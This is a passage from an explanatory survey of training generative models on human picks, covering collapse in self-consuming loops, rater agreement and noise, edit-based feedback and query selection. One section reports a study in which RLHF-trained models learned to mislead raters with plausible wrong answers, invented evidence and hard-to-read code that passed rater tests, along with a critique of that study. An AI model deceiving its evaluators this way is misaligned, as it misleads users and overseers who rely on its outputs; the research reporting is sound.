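The proof assumes that everyone has the same fixed reward, that picks are unlimited and that each new model reproduces them perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and a program kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to generating aeroplanes within ten rounds.

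In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it recognised. Although this reward did not target any particular class, the class proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A human preference for sharp or easily recognisable pictures could similarly reduce the range of subjects, but these tests used no human raters.

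### Adding real data in every round

A developer can slow or stop the collapse by adding data from outside the loop. If a share m of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real photographs, the probabilities become

p_{t+1}(x) = m p_ref(x) + (1 − m) p_t(x) H(x)

The reference data keep reintroducing outputs that the picks remove. In the earlier example, with half of the reference data good and very many candidates per pick, the share of good outputs now levels off below 100%. It settles at 92.7% if 10% of the training data are reference data, at 68.3% if half are, and at 52.7% if 90% are. More reference data preserve more variety but limit how much the model improves.

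Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model starting from the reference distribution still gains reward. They also prove a limit on how far it can drift, but only if m, the share of data from the reference, is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates per pick. That share is more than half with two candidates and more than 75% with four. At K = 4 and m = 90%, the KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.41 nats. The example suggests that much less reference data can be enough. On CIFAR-10 with two thirds real images, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off.

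Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved a stronger result under the same condition. The model approaches a single final distribution from any starting point, and each round shrinks its distance from that distribution to at most K(1 − m) of the previous distance. With four candidates (K = 4) and 80% reference data (m = 0.8), that factor is 0.8. The case with less reference data and a limited number of candidates is still an open question.

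### Raters who disagree

Zhao and colleagues also modeled raters who are inconsistent or have different tastes, by adding a random amount to each candidate's reward. Without reference data, the model still collapses, now to the outputs with the highest average of exp(reward). A tiny change in the rewards can make it collapse to different outputs.

Averaging the exponential of the reward across raters can favour divisive outputs. Suppose everyone gives one picture a reward of 0.4, while half the raters give another picture 1 and the other half give it −1. The average exp(reward) is 1.49 for the first picture and 1.54 for the second. With very large candidate sets, the divisive picture, whose average reward is zero, eventually displaces the one everybody likes.

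In this model, the random amounts are independent for each candidate, as if a different person had judged each picture. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead assume that one person judges the whole set by a consistent taste. Group 1 makes a share q of the picks with reward r₁, and group 2 makes the rest with reward r₂. With many candidates, the update is

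p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) [ q exp(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x)) / Z₂ ]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) over the model's current outputs. When group 2's favourites become rare, Z₂ falls, so each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. Group 2 still supplies the same share of the training data, and in a large set it can usually find something it likes.

The protection depends on how strongly the groups disagree. Take a model with only two outputs, A and B. Group 1 prefers A by a reward gap d, and group 2 prefers B by the same gap. Writing κ = exp(−d), the share of A settles at

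( q − κ(1 − q) ) / (1 − κ)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. If group 1 makes 60% of the picks and the gap is 2.3, A settles at 62%, close to the group's share of the picks. If the gap is 0.4 or less, B disappears. The minority then doesn't prefer B strongly enough to make up for the majority's picks of A.

Falahati and colleagues prove a similar result for many outputs, assuming that everything outside the two groups' favourites becomes less common in each round. As the gap grows, the share of outputs that are each group's favourites approaches that group's share of the picks. Falahati and colleagues compare this division to a bargain. If each group's alternative is a model that produces only the other group's favourites, the division maximises the product of the two groups' gains, weighted by q and 1 − q.

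Their CIFAR-10 experiments support this only in part. Programs that favored particular classes picked the images. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the class proportions, which is 0 for a single class, 0.69 for an even split between two and 2.30 for an even split among all ten. They measured image quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when the two are more alike.

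| Preferences behind the picks | Entropy of the classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 100.0 |
| Two, with 30% and 70% of the picks | 0.036 | 83.2 |
| Two, with 40% and 60% | 0.791 | 80.2 |
| Two, with 50% each | 1.098 | 77.6 |
| Five, with 20% each | 1.687 | 35.9 |

Equal preferences clearly preserved variety, but when a minority had 30% of the picks, its favourites almost vanished. The measured entropy was 0.036, which corresponds to a split of roughly 99.4% to 0.6%. If the minority had kept 30% of the images, the entropy would have been about 0.61. The theory assumes unlimited samples and perfect training, and minorities appear to need a larger share of the picks without either.

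### Owners and users who pick in turn

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) examines a loop in which two parties take turns selecting a model's outputs. The model's owner first selects outputs for training. The public then selects among the new model's outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them, and these selections join the training data for later rounds. The original human data gradually become a negligible share of the total.

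If both parties have the same favourites, the model collapses to those. If their favourites overlap, only the outputs in the overlap survive. If they have no favourites in common, then under the theorem the model keeps only the owner's favourites, and the public only affects which of these become most common. The researchers also prove that such a loop can't simultaneously keep both parties' separate favourites, treat the parties symmetrically and make the outcome independent of the starting model.

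Disagreement doesn't preserve variety here because both parties must approve an output, whereas in the two-group model only one group had to pick it.

The owner's advantage depends on how the public's picks return to the training data. Suppose each new model learned only from outputs that both the owner and the public had selected, each from many candidates. A full round would multiply each output's probability by exp(r_owner + r_public), before rescaling. The order of the two selections would not matter, and the output with the highest total reward would eventually dominate, even if it were neither party's favourite.

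An experiment with GPT-2 doesn't settle the matter. Programs stood in for the owner and the public, and preferred texts of different lengths. When the public wanted five or six words, the texts settled at about four. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise in the first case but would match the owner's preference in the second.

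### Tastes that change and models that share data

The results so far assume fixed preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes move slightly towards the model's average output each round. Without reference data, almost any output can then become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' tastes. The exceptions are outputs with the same features as another output, because users' picks don't favour either one.

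In a CIFAR-10 test, simulated users who initially liked aeroplanes raised the proportion of aeroplanes in the model's output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially liked cats drove the same model towards cats. When real images made up 90% of the training data in each round, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data lead to the same outcome from any starting point, but with the experiment's settings, their condition would allow only about one picked sample in ten billion. They note that such bounds describe the worst case. The experiment worked with 10%, so it is better evidence than the theorem for the practical value of real data.

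They also tested whether the choice of reference data matters. The aim was to keep four classes at 8% or more each while the simulated users preferred aeroplanes. When half of the data were real images spread evenly over the classes, all four fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A mixture concentrated on the classes at risk kept them at 8.4% to 11.3% with only a third of the data real, but the invented cost of collecting the images was about 7% higher.

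Several models can also learn from each other's outputs, as when one writes captions for pictures and another draws pictures from captions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more human picks for one model can then reduce how well that model satisfies its own users. The picks change what the first model produces, which changes the second model's training data, and the second model's outputs then become training data for the first. When a model trains in isolation on its own outputs, honest picks always help. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious picks can systematically push a model away from what users want.

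### Rare outputs lost by chance

A model can lose variety even if nobody prefers one output to another. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calls this *drift* and separates it from *selection*, the effect of people or programs deciding which texts to publish. The analysis uses n-gram models, which predict the next word from the last few by counting how often each word followed them in earlier text. Each generation of models learns from text that earlier generations partly wrote.

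If a word makes up a share μ of the text, a new batch of M independently drawn words will lack it with probability (1 − μ)^M. A batch of 120,000 words has about a 30% chance of lacking a word that occurs once in every 100,000. The word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but if each new batch replaces all the old text, a word missing from one batch can't return. Biologists use the same mathematics, the Wright-Fisher model, for rare genes in small populations.

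Picks from a limited number of candidate sets would also cause random drift. If each of 2,500 independent picks in a round has a 0.1% chance of being a certain type of image, that type will be absent from about 8% of rounds, even if users like it as much as everything else. A model may therefore lose some variety by chance, not because of users' tastes.

The effect of selection depends on what it rewards. Riis considers models that look several words ahead before choosing the next one. If everything they generate is published, the text eventually loses any structure that a model without lookahead couldn't produce. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, some longer-range structure survives. In a small exact calculation, a measure of this structure fell almost to zero in the first case and levelled off above zero in the second. The paper gives two different values for that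 final level, 0.109 and 2.57 bits.

Text can become more structured without becoming more varied. In a test on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, filtering for passages that the model could continue made the text more repetitive. This is compatible with Ferbach and colleagues' result, which is about how many different outputs survive, not how complex each one is.

Riis also points out a drawback of publishing only successful work. A later model can learn to imitate finished proofs and working programs, but it has no failed attempts to learn from about how to search for a solution. Winner-only datasets have the same gap. It is uncertain how far these results apply to current language models, since Riis doesn't claim that those models behave like n-gram models.

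### Regenerated replies and accepted code

People show which outputs they prefer in many other ways when they use AI products. They can ask a chatbot to redo its reply, accept a line of code an editor suggests, or correct a draft email before sending it. Companies could record these actions in large numbers without asking anyone to label anything.

The evidence that companies train on these traces is weaker than for FeedME's ratings or Midjourney's picks. For example, OpenAI's policy on individual users' content lets it train on a conversation that contains a regenerated reply unless the user opts out, but the policy doesn't show that OpenAI treats the first reply as a rejected candidate.

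These traces are also harder to interpret than a pick from four pictures. Someone who asks for a new reply has seen only the first one, so the request shows at most that they expect something better. If they then continue from the second reply, they may prefer it, or they may not have compared the two.

A programmer who accepts a suggestion is choosing it over the code they would otherwise have to write, which logs don't record. Suppose the suggestion has a reward of 1. Under the Luce rule with β = 1, the programmer accepts it 73% of the time if writing the code by hand has a reward of 0, and 95% of the time if they are tired and that reward is −2. A company that sees only the acceptance rate could think its suggestions had improved when programmers were just more tired, which is the same kind of error as assuming the wrong choice set.

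### Edits as preferences

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, assume that a user who edits a draft prefers the result to the original. They don't assume that the result is ideal, since most people fix a few faults and stop. Winner-only training would imitate the edited text as if it were a perfect example, whereas coactive learning trains on both the draft and the edited version.

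Their algorithm, CoRLL, repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes one or more drafts, and the user sees the one with the highest implied reward, which CoRLL computes from the policy's probabilities as DPO does.
2. The user edits the draft.
3. DPO updates the policy, with the edited text as the chosen output and the draft as the unchosen one.

The theory measures an edit by the fraction α of the possible improvement that it achieves. If the best possible reply has a reward of 10, the draft 4 and the edited version 7, then α is 0.5. The draft's shortfall of 6 is the improvement of 3 divided by α. In the idealised version of the method, the user always sees the text that the model ranks highest, so every real improvement is also a pair that the model ranked wrongly. This gives the bound

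average shortfall ≤ (average ranking loss + average noise) / α

where the ranking loss counts each wrongly ranked pair by its difference in reward, and the noise covers edits that help too little or make the text worse. As the model learns to rank drafts and edits correctly, its drafts must therefore approach the best possible reply, apart from the noise. Weak edits with a small α make the bound looser, but the model can still learn from them.

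Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL with a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter assistant. The main comparison was between CoRLL, using edits that only slightly improved each draft, and ordinary training on choices between two of the model's own outputs. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's texts with those of the model before training.

| Task | Preferred after training on edits | Preferred after training on choices |
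|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67% | 56% |
| Assistant replies | 59% | 54% |

Editing just the last five tokens of a summary was enough to improve the policy. In a smaller test with film reviews, the policy kept learning even when about 40% of the edits made the text worse.

The edits in these experiments came from a second language model that had already learned from each task's preference data, not from people. Unlike a choice between two outputs, its edits could introduce wording that the policy would rarely have produced. The results show that such edits can carry more information than choices, but real users may change a draft for reasons unrelated to its quality. If someone moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, the edit reflects a fact the model couldn't have known, and training on it as a general preference would teach the model nothing useful.

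Drafts that users leave unchanged are ambiguous too. The user may have thought the draft was excellent or merely good enough, or may have sent it without reading it. CoRLL learns nothing from these drafts because there is no second text to compare them with, while winner-only training would imitate them.

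## How much effort choosing takes and how consistent raters are

A pick is useful for training only if it reflects something lasting about the candidates, so that another rater, or the same rater a week later, would probably make the same pick. In the Luce rule, β stands for this reliability. Researchers can't observe β directly, so they measure agreement rates.

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five hired raters, and two of the researchers later answered 100 of these questions themselves. When choosing among four texts, the two researchers picked the same one only about 60% of the time, although they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent.

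### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who pick at random agree 25% of the time with four candidates and 50% of the time with two. To compare studies with different numbers of options, we can subtract the chance rate from the observed rate a, and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance:

corrected agreement = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Random picks score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. A rate of 60% on four-way picks becomes 0.47.

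The table also includes the raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT and two sources from 2025. In *TaP*, people compared 300 pairs of responses and could call a tie. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people without AI tools relabelled pairs that already had a human label.

| Who agreed, and on what | Options | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, happy continuations | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Two researchers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
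| Two hired raters, happy continuations | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Two hired raters, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| InstructGPT raters who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT raters who did not | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *TaP* raters | 3 | about 80% | 0.70 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, objective tasks | 2 | 81% | 0.62 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, other tasks | 2 | 76% | 0.52 |

Ziegler and colleagues are inconsistent about what their agreement figures for hired raters measure. In the main text, they give 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired raters. In the appendix, they give the same figures as the agreement among hired raters, and report that researchers and hired raters agreed 44% of the time for continuations and 38% for summaries. The table follows the appendix, which lists every combination with a margin of error. Either way, the hired raters' corrected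 agreement was well below the researchers'.

The formula assumes that a guessing rater uses every option equally often, but this is doubtful when one option is a tie. If the *TaP* raters almost never called a tie, they would agree by chance closer to 50% of the time, and their score would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Two common statistics, Cohen's κ (kappa) and Krippendorff's α (alpha), instead estimate chance agreement from how often raters used each option.

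In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest, and agreement among the other five was α = 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, their agreement averaged κ = 0.68.

Agreement between raters can also be close to chance. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an average α of 0.048 among readers who compared 60 pairs of texts for psychological depth. When they judged which text provoked more emotion, α was −0.006, slightly worse than chance.

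### How filtering raises agreement

Published agreement figures also depend on which labels a developer keeps. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five raters scored each response from 0 to 4, and their initial scores for helpfulness had a κ of 0.465. The developers then removed raters they didn't trust and kept only the three scores that agreed most for each response, which raised κ to 0.706.

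Part of that increase would occur even if raters chose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping the best-matching three always produces perfect agreement. With five possible scores, the effect is weaker but still raises agreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) instead uses the individual raters' judgments. The preferences implied by their HelpSteer2 scores had a κ of only 0.389. In MultiPref, a dataset where four people judged each pair, κ was 0.268.

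*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers 40,476 samples, reports a κ of 0.890. The κ values from HelpSteer and MultiPref all weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-step difference counts 1 and a four-step difference counts 16. Two raters who often choose different responses when the two are close in quality can therefore still have a high κ.

### Asking the same person twice

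Low agreement between two raters doesn't prove that their tastes differ. Suppose two raters have identical rewards for the four summaries in the first section and follow the Luce rule with β = 1. They would pick the same summary only 40% of the time, about as often as the hired raters of 2019, and each would repeat their own pick at the same rate. With β = 2, both figures would rise to 71%.

To separate differences in taste from inconsistency, a developer has to show the same person the same candidates again. Most datasets don't include such repeats, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

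In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The model was given personal facts about them for only one of the answers. Three days later, ten of the people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
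| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68%) |

A tie on the second occasion counted as a change, so the chance rate was probably between a third and a half. That puts the figure corrected for chance between 0.36 and 0.52. The sample is small, but the inconsistency is surprising because people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

Ghafouri and colleagues found even larger swings in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies. One rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical texts at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion but had to answer anyway.

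In another 14 cases, the researchers thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers inferred these reasons from the content and chose the cases because they were inconsistent, so the numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are.

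Raters are more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay, every new rating was within one point of the old one. They also gave the top score to 46 of 48 pairs of identical responses. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from vague questions such as "which is better?"

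### What noise costs

Suppose one of two candidates is better, and each rater independently votes for it with probability q. After n votes, its expected share is q, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For this expected share to be z standard deviations above one half, the number of votes must be

n = 4z² q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The table uses z = 2.

| Chance that a rater is right (q) | Two raters agree | Corrected agreement | Votes needed |
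|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 96 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 21 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 7 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 2.25 |

The formula is only approximate for so few votes, but the difference is large. Raters who are right 60% of the time must cast about 43 times as many votes as raters who are right 90% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is q² + (1 − q)². With two options, the chance-corrected agreement is exactly (2q − 1)², the denominator of the formula. Halving this agreement more than doubles the number of votes needed.

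A developer rarely collects 96 votes on one pair. A reward model can combine single picks from many similar pairs, but it still needs more picks when each one is noisier.

This calculation also shows how accurate a reward model could be. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted their preferences with 72.4% accuracy. A model could be more accurate than that, because it could always predict the more popular answer, whereas a second rater makes random mistakes. If every pair were equally hard, the agreement rate would imply q = 84%, and such a model would be right 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and guessed on the rest, it would be right only 72.6% of the time. The real limit is between these two figures.

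### How long a judgment takes

Judging text usually takes much longer than the few seconds raters needed for short robot clips. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average conversation has about 2,600 characters before the responses, and each response has about 1,700. A rater comparing two responses therefore reads roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each person produced about nine usable judgments in a task of about 30 minutes, or about one every three minutes, including the time they spent listing facts about themselves. At $14 an hour, each one cost about 75 cents in wages.

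Checking whether something is correct can take longer still. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes to check a program. They used all three minutes for the answers and about nine for the programs. Even when the models had not gone through reinforcement learning, the raters misjudged over 40% of the answers and 31% of the programs.

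The best number of candidates depends on how much text they share. A rater choosing among K summaries of a Reddit post has to read the post only once. With the longest posts and summaries used in 2019 (500 and 75 tokens), the rater reads 500 + 75 × K tokens, and the choice provides at most log₂ K bits of information.

| Summaries shown | Tokens to read | Most information per pick | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
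|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650 | 1 bit | 1.5 |
| 4 | 800 | 2 bits | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1,100 | 3 bits | 2.7 |
| 16 | 1,700 | 4 bits | 2.4 |

Most of the gain comes from showing raters four summaries instead of two. When there is no shared text to read, as with pieces of music, picking from four takes twice as long as picking from two and provides at most twice as much information, so there is no gain.

These figures assume that a rater reads everything once and makes no mistakes. Larger sets probably cause more errors. Ziegler and colleagues note that often every summary in a set had some fault, so raters had to decide whether an inaccuracy was worse than, say, a missing point. This made it hard even for the researchers to choose consistently.

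### Comparing, scoring and order

Comparing responses may not be easier than scoring them. *HelpSteer* (2023) used scores partly because the work of scoring grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible comparisons grows with its square. Nine responses need nine scores but form 36 pairs. This argument is weaker if raters don't compare every pair, since finding the best of nine takes eight comparisons and a full ranking can take as few as 19.

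Comparisons avoid the problem of raters using the same scale differently, but the available agreement figures don't show that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. HelpSteer2's unfiltered scores had a higher κ than MultiPref's comparisons, although the texts and raters were different. Scoring and comparing can even produce opposite answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher number.

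The order of the candidates had little effect in *LLMAdBench* (2026), where people compared responses containing advertisements. Leaving out ties, they chose the response on the left 50.8% of the time when the advertisements had labels and 50.9% when they didn't. Individual raters varied by five to six percentage points, no more than chance would produce with about 49 comparisons each. Order within a response may matter more. Shuffling the candidates doesn't remove the "prefix bias" that Lambert describes, in which the beginning of a response has too much influence on the choice.

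### Forty hours of rating folk tunes

In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes working as the only rater to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. Branwen used the published code from the 2019 OpenAI project. A script played about ten seconds each of two tunes, and Branwen chose one or called a tie. After a batch of ratings, the reward model and then the policy were trained further, and the policy wrote new tunes.

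Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen completed about 23 rounds and 7,429 ratings. The number of judgments was somewhat lower, because the script recorded each tie as two ratings, one win for each tune. Each pair took about 20 seconds, so the work took more than 40 hours. Branwen managed about 200 ratings in a one-hour session before becoming exhausted, and couldn't read while listening without forgetting the first tune before the second had finished.

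The ratings didn't improve the music. In a blind test with longer excerpts, Branwen preferred the tune from the model trained on the ratings in 93 of 210 pairs (44%, though Branwen reports 46%). If the two models were equally good, this count would usually fall between 90 and 120, so the trained model wasn't clearly worse, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

During training, the policy repeatedly collapsed into repeating one note or phrase, and the reward model did not penalise this enough. Branwen wrote rules that automatically marked such tunes, and tunes in broken notation, as losers, which brought the total to 25,508 ratings. Branwen also tried a stronger KL penalty, but the policy still collapsed.

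Branwen mainly suspects that there were too few ratings, since summaries had taken up to 60,000 picks. The number of ratings may not fully explain the failure, though, because the style tasks of 2019 succeeded with 5,000 four-way picks. Those picks convey at most 10,000 bits, and the 7,429 pairwise ratings could convey not much less. Another possible reason is that GPT-2 could probably already distinguish happy text from sad, but may not have had a comparable ability to distinguish good tunes from bad.

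The choice of pairs could also be to blame. In 2019, the texts in each set continued the same passage, whereas Branwen's two tunes had nothing in common. When two tunes differ in every respect, choosing one gives little indication of which difference mattered. The automatic ratings may have made this worse by teaching the reward model to recognise broken notation instead of good music. The script was designed not to repeat comparisons, so it is unknown how consistent Branwen's ratings were.

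Branwen had first tried poetry but soon gave up. Poems took too long to judge, and each one was flawed in a different way.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

More votes cancel out raters' errors only if those errors are independent. If most raters share a mistake, more votes make the wrong answer look more certain. Agreement rates can't reveal this, because raters who share a mistake also agree with each other.

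Wen and colleagues tested whether models could learn to exploit such mistakes during training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. They trained the models with PPO on three rewards. For the question task, they used a general reward model, trained on users' choices between chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of such arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

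They then hired 35 people to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs, before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Answers, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

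After training, people approved of the models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. Raters didn't put in less effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the original. Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

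The programming results also show that raters can share much of their error. Their judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, two raters' judgments would have correlated at about 0.49², or 0.24.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the cause of these results. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

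Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judgments. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

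Wen's group replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that many developers also cut long texts. The group said it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. It stands by its claim that the deception was unintended.

The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's outputs even when they put in as much effort. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, especially for questions about stories, because a developer would normally give the model the text it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on feedback from ordinary users has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

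A perfectly consistent rater may still be judging the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters asked to choose the more "helpful" reply. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own picks exactly, so checking each rater's consistency wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

### Making picks more reliable

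With a tie option, raters don't have to invent a preference, but they differ in how readily they use it. A developer can also ask raters how strong each preference is and discard the weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments for its reward model, 291 of 821 pairs, because the "slightly better" ones were very inconsistent.

Repeated labels help when errors are independent. If one reader's judgment has reliability ρ, the average of k readers has reliability

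kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging the ratings of five readers is enough to reach a reliability of 0.8 when ρ = 0.47, but it takes 76 readers when ρ = 0.05. This makes averaging impractical for questions like psychological depth, where readers hardly agree.

A *rater model* estimates how reliable each person is and weights their votes accordingly. If rater i is right with probability qᵢ and the errors are independent, the best weight for a vote between two candidates is log(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. But qᵢ is hard to estimate. If the estimate comes from agreement with other raters, the model gives more weight to people who share the majority's mistakes.

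Removing inconsistent raters can change the results as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests, because consistent raters gave harm scores that were on average about 13 points higher out of 100. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will also look consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

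Developers can also train and test raters before and during the work. For *HelpSteer*, about 200 raters took a course that ended with a test on 35 responses. The company that supplied raters to Ziegler and colleagues mixed in questions on which trusted raters had agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. In a short project, these test questions and the discarded work can easily take more labour than the usable picks. Lambert expects developers to throw out more of the early batches in a contract, while they and the raters are still settling the instructions.

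Instructions can help raters focus on what matters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters had to focus on substance and explain their choices in writing. About 90% of the explanations mentioned qualities such as helpfulness or correctness, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreement with the user. However, raters may not have written down, or even noticed, everything that influenced them.

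Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters what is wrong with a summary, which is a less ambiguous question. Two raters may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

Tools can help raters with facts they can't easily check. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people without AI tools matched earlier human labels 81% of the time on objective tasks and 76% on others. People who had help from language models and saw similar labelled examples matched them 93% and 84% of the time. The earlier labels weren't known to be correct, so a mistake that both groups made would count as a match.

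## Getting more from each choice, 2019 to 2026

Besides making picks more reliable, a developer can decide which candidates a rater sees. Sampling another response takes little compute, but a rater may need minutes to read it. In *active query selection*, the policy therefore produces many candidates, a program estimates how much the trainer would learn from a choice between any two of them, and the rater sees only the pair with the highest estimate. The disagreement rule of 2017 was an early version, with mixed results.

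### Uncertainty about the answer and the rater's own uncertainty

A common measure of a question's value is its *expected information gain*, the quantity calculated earlier for the delivery robot's candidate sets. The trainer keeps a collection of reward functions r that are all plausible given the answers so far. Each one predicts a probability P(a | r) for every possible answer a to the question Q. The gain is

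I(Q) = H( average of P(a | r) ) − average of H( P(a | r) )

where both averages run over the plausible reward functions. H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the trainer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the trainer knew the rater's rewards exactly, because the rater isn't perfectly consistent.

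*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed why the second term matters. In its example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for plates, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split this range in half, but nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer is almost random.

As a simplified numerical example, suppose each extra metre per second is worth either +0.5 or −0.5 to the person, both values are equally likely, and β = 1.

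| Question | Chance of the first option if the person likes speed | Chance if they dislike it | Uncertainty about the answer | Rater's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 or 4.9 m/s | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1 bit | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 8 or 2 m/s | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1 bit | 0.275 bits | 0.725 bits |
| No collision or a collision, at equal speed | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.275 bits | 0.275 bits | 0 bits |

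The trainer is equally unsure how the person will answer the two questions about speed, but the choice between 8 and 2 gives about 400 times as much information. It moves the trainer's belief from 50% to 95%, while the near-tie moves it only to 52.5%. The question about the collision is as easy for the person as the choice between 8 and 2, but the trainer can already predict the answer.

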